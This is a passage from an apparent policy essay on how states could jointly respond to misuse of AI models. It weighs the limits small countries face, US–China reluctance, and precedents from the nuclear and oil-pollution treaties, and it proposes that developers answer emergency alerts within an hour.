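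The procedure would work better for powerful states. A small country may lack the specialists to trace an attack within hours, and blocking an American model could disrupt its own businesses more than the developer's. The home state could also retaliate with unfriendly but lawful measures, such as withdrawing aid. An essay on Australia in Thinkable Review argues that even a middle power's regulator would have no influence over the few American companies that make the models if the country had no AI industry of its own. It argues that such countries should instead enforce concrete liability laws and build domestic systems on open models. Shared investigators would help small countries with the technical work. A group of them could also run one contact office and send joint alerts, which would give the home state more to lose by retaliating, though they would still depend on foreign models.

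The most serious objection is that the United States and China may not agree to any of these procedures. The Straits Times reported that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. Even an existing channel may fail in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The proposed rules therefore let the affected state act if the home state does not answer.

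Negotiations could also take too long. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, as warning that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking. The older treaties varied in speed. Governments adopted the nuclear convention, which only required states to share information, five months after Chernobyl, and it entered into force a month later. The oil convention, which allowed states to interfere with each other's ships, did not enter into force until 1975, eight years after the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground. A duty to send and answer alerts is therefore a more realistic early goal than a right to block.

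Willing governments could adopt the procedure among themselves without waiting for the two largest home states. This would at least give them common standards of evidence and a practised way to make joint demands. They could also require any developer that sells in their markets to answer emergency alerts within an hour, which would often be enough to stop misuse of a hosted model.
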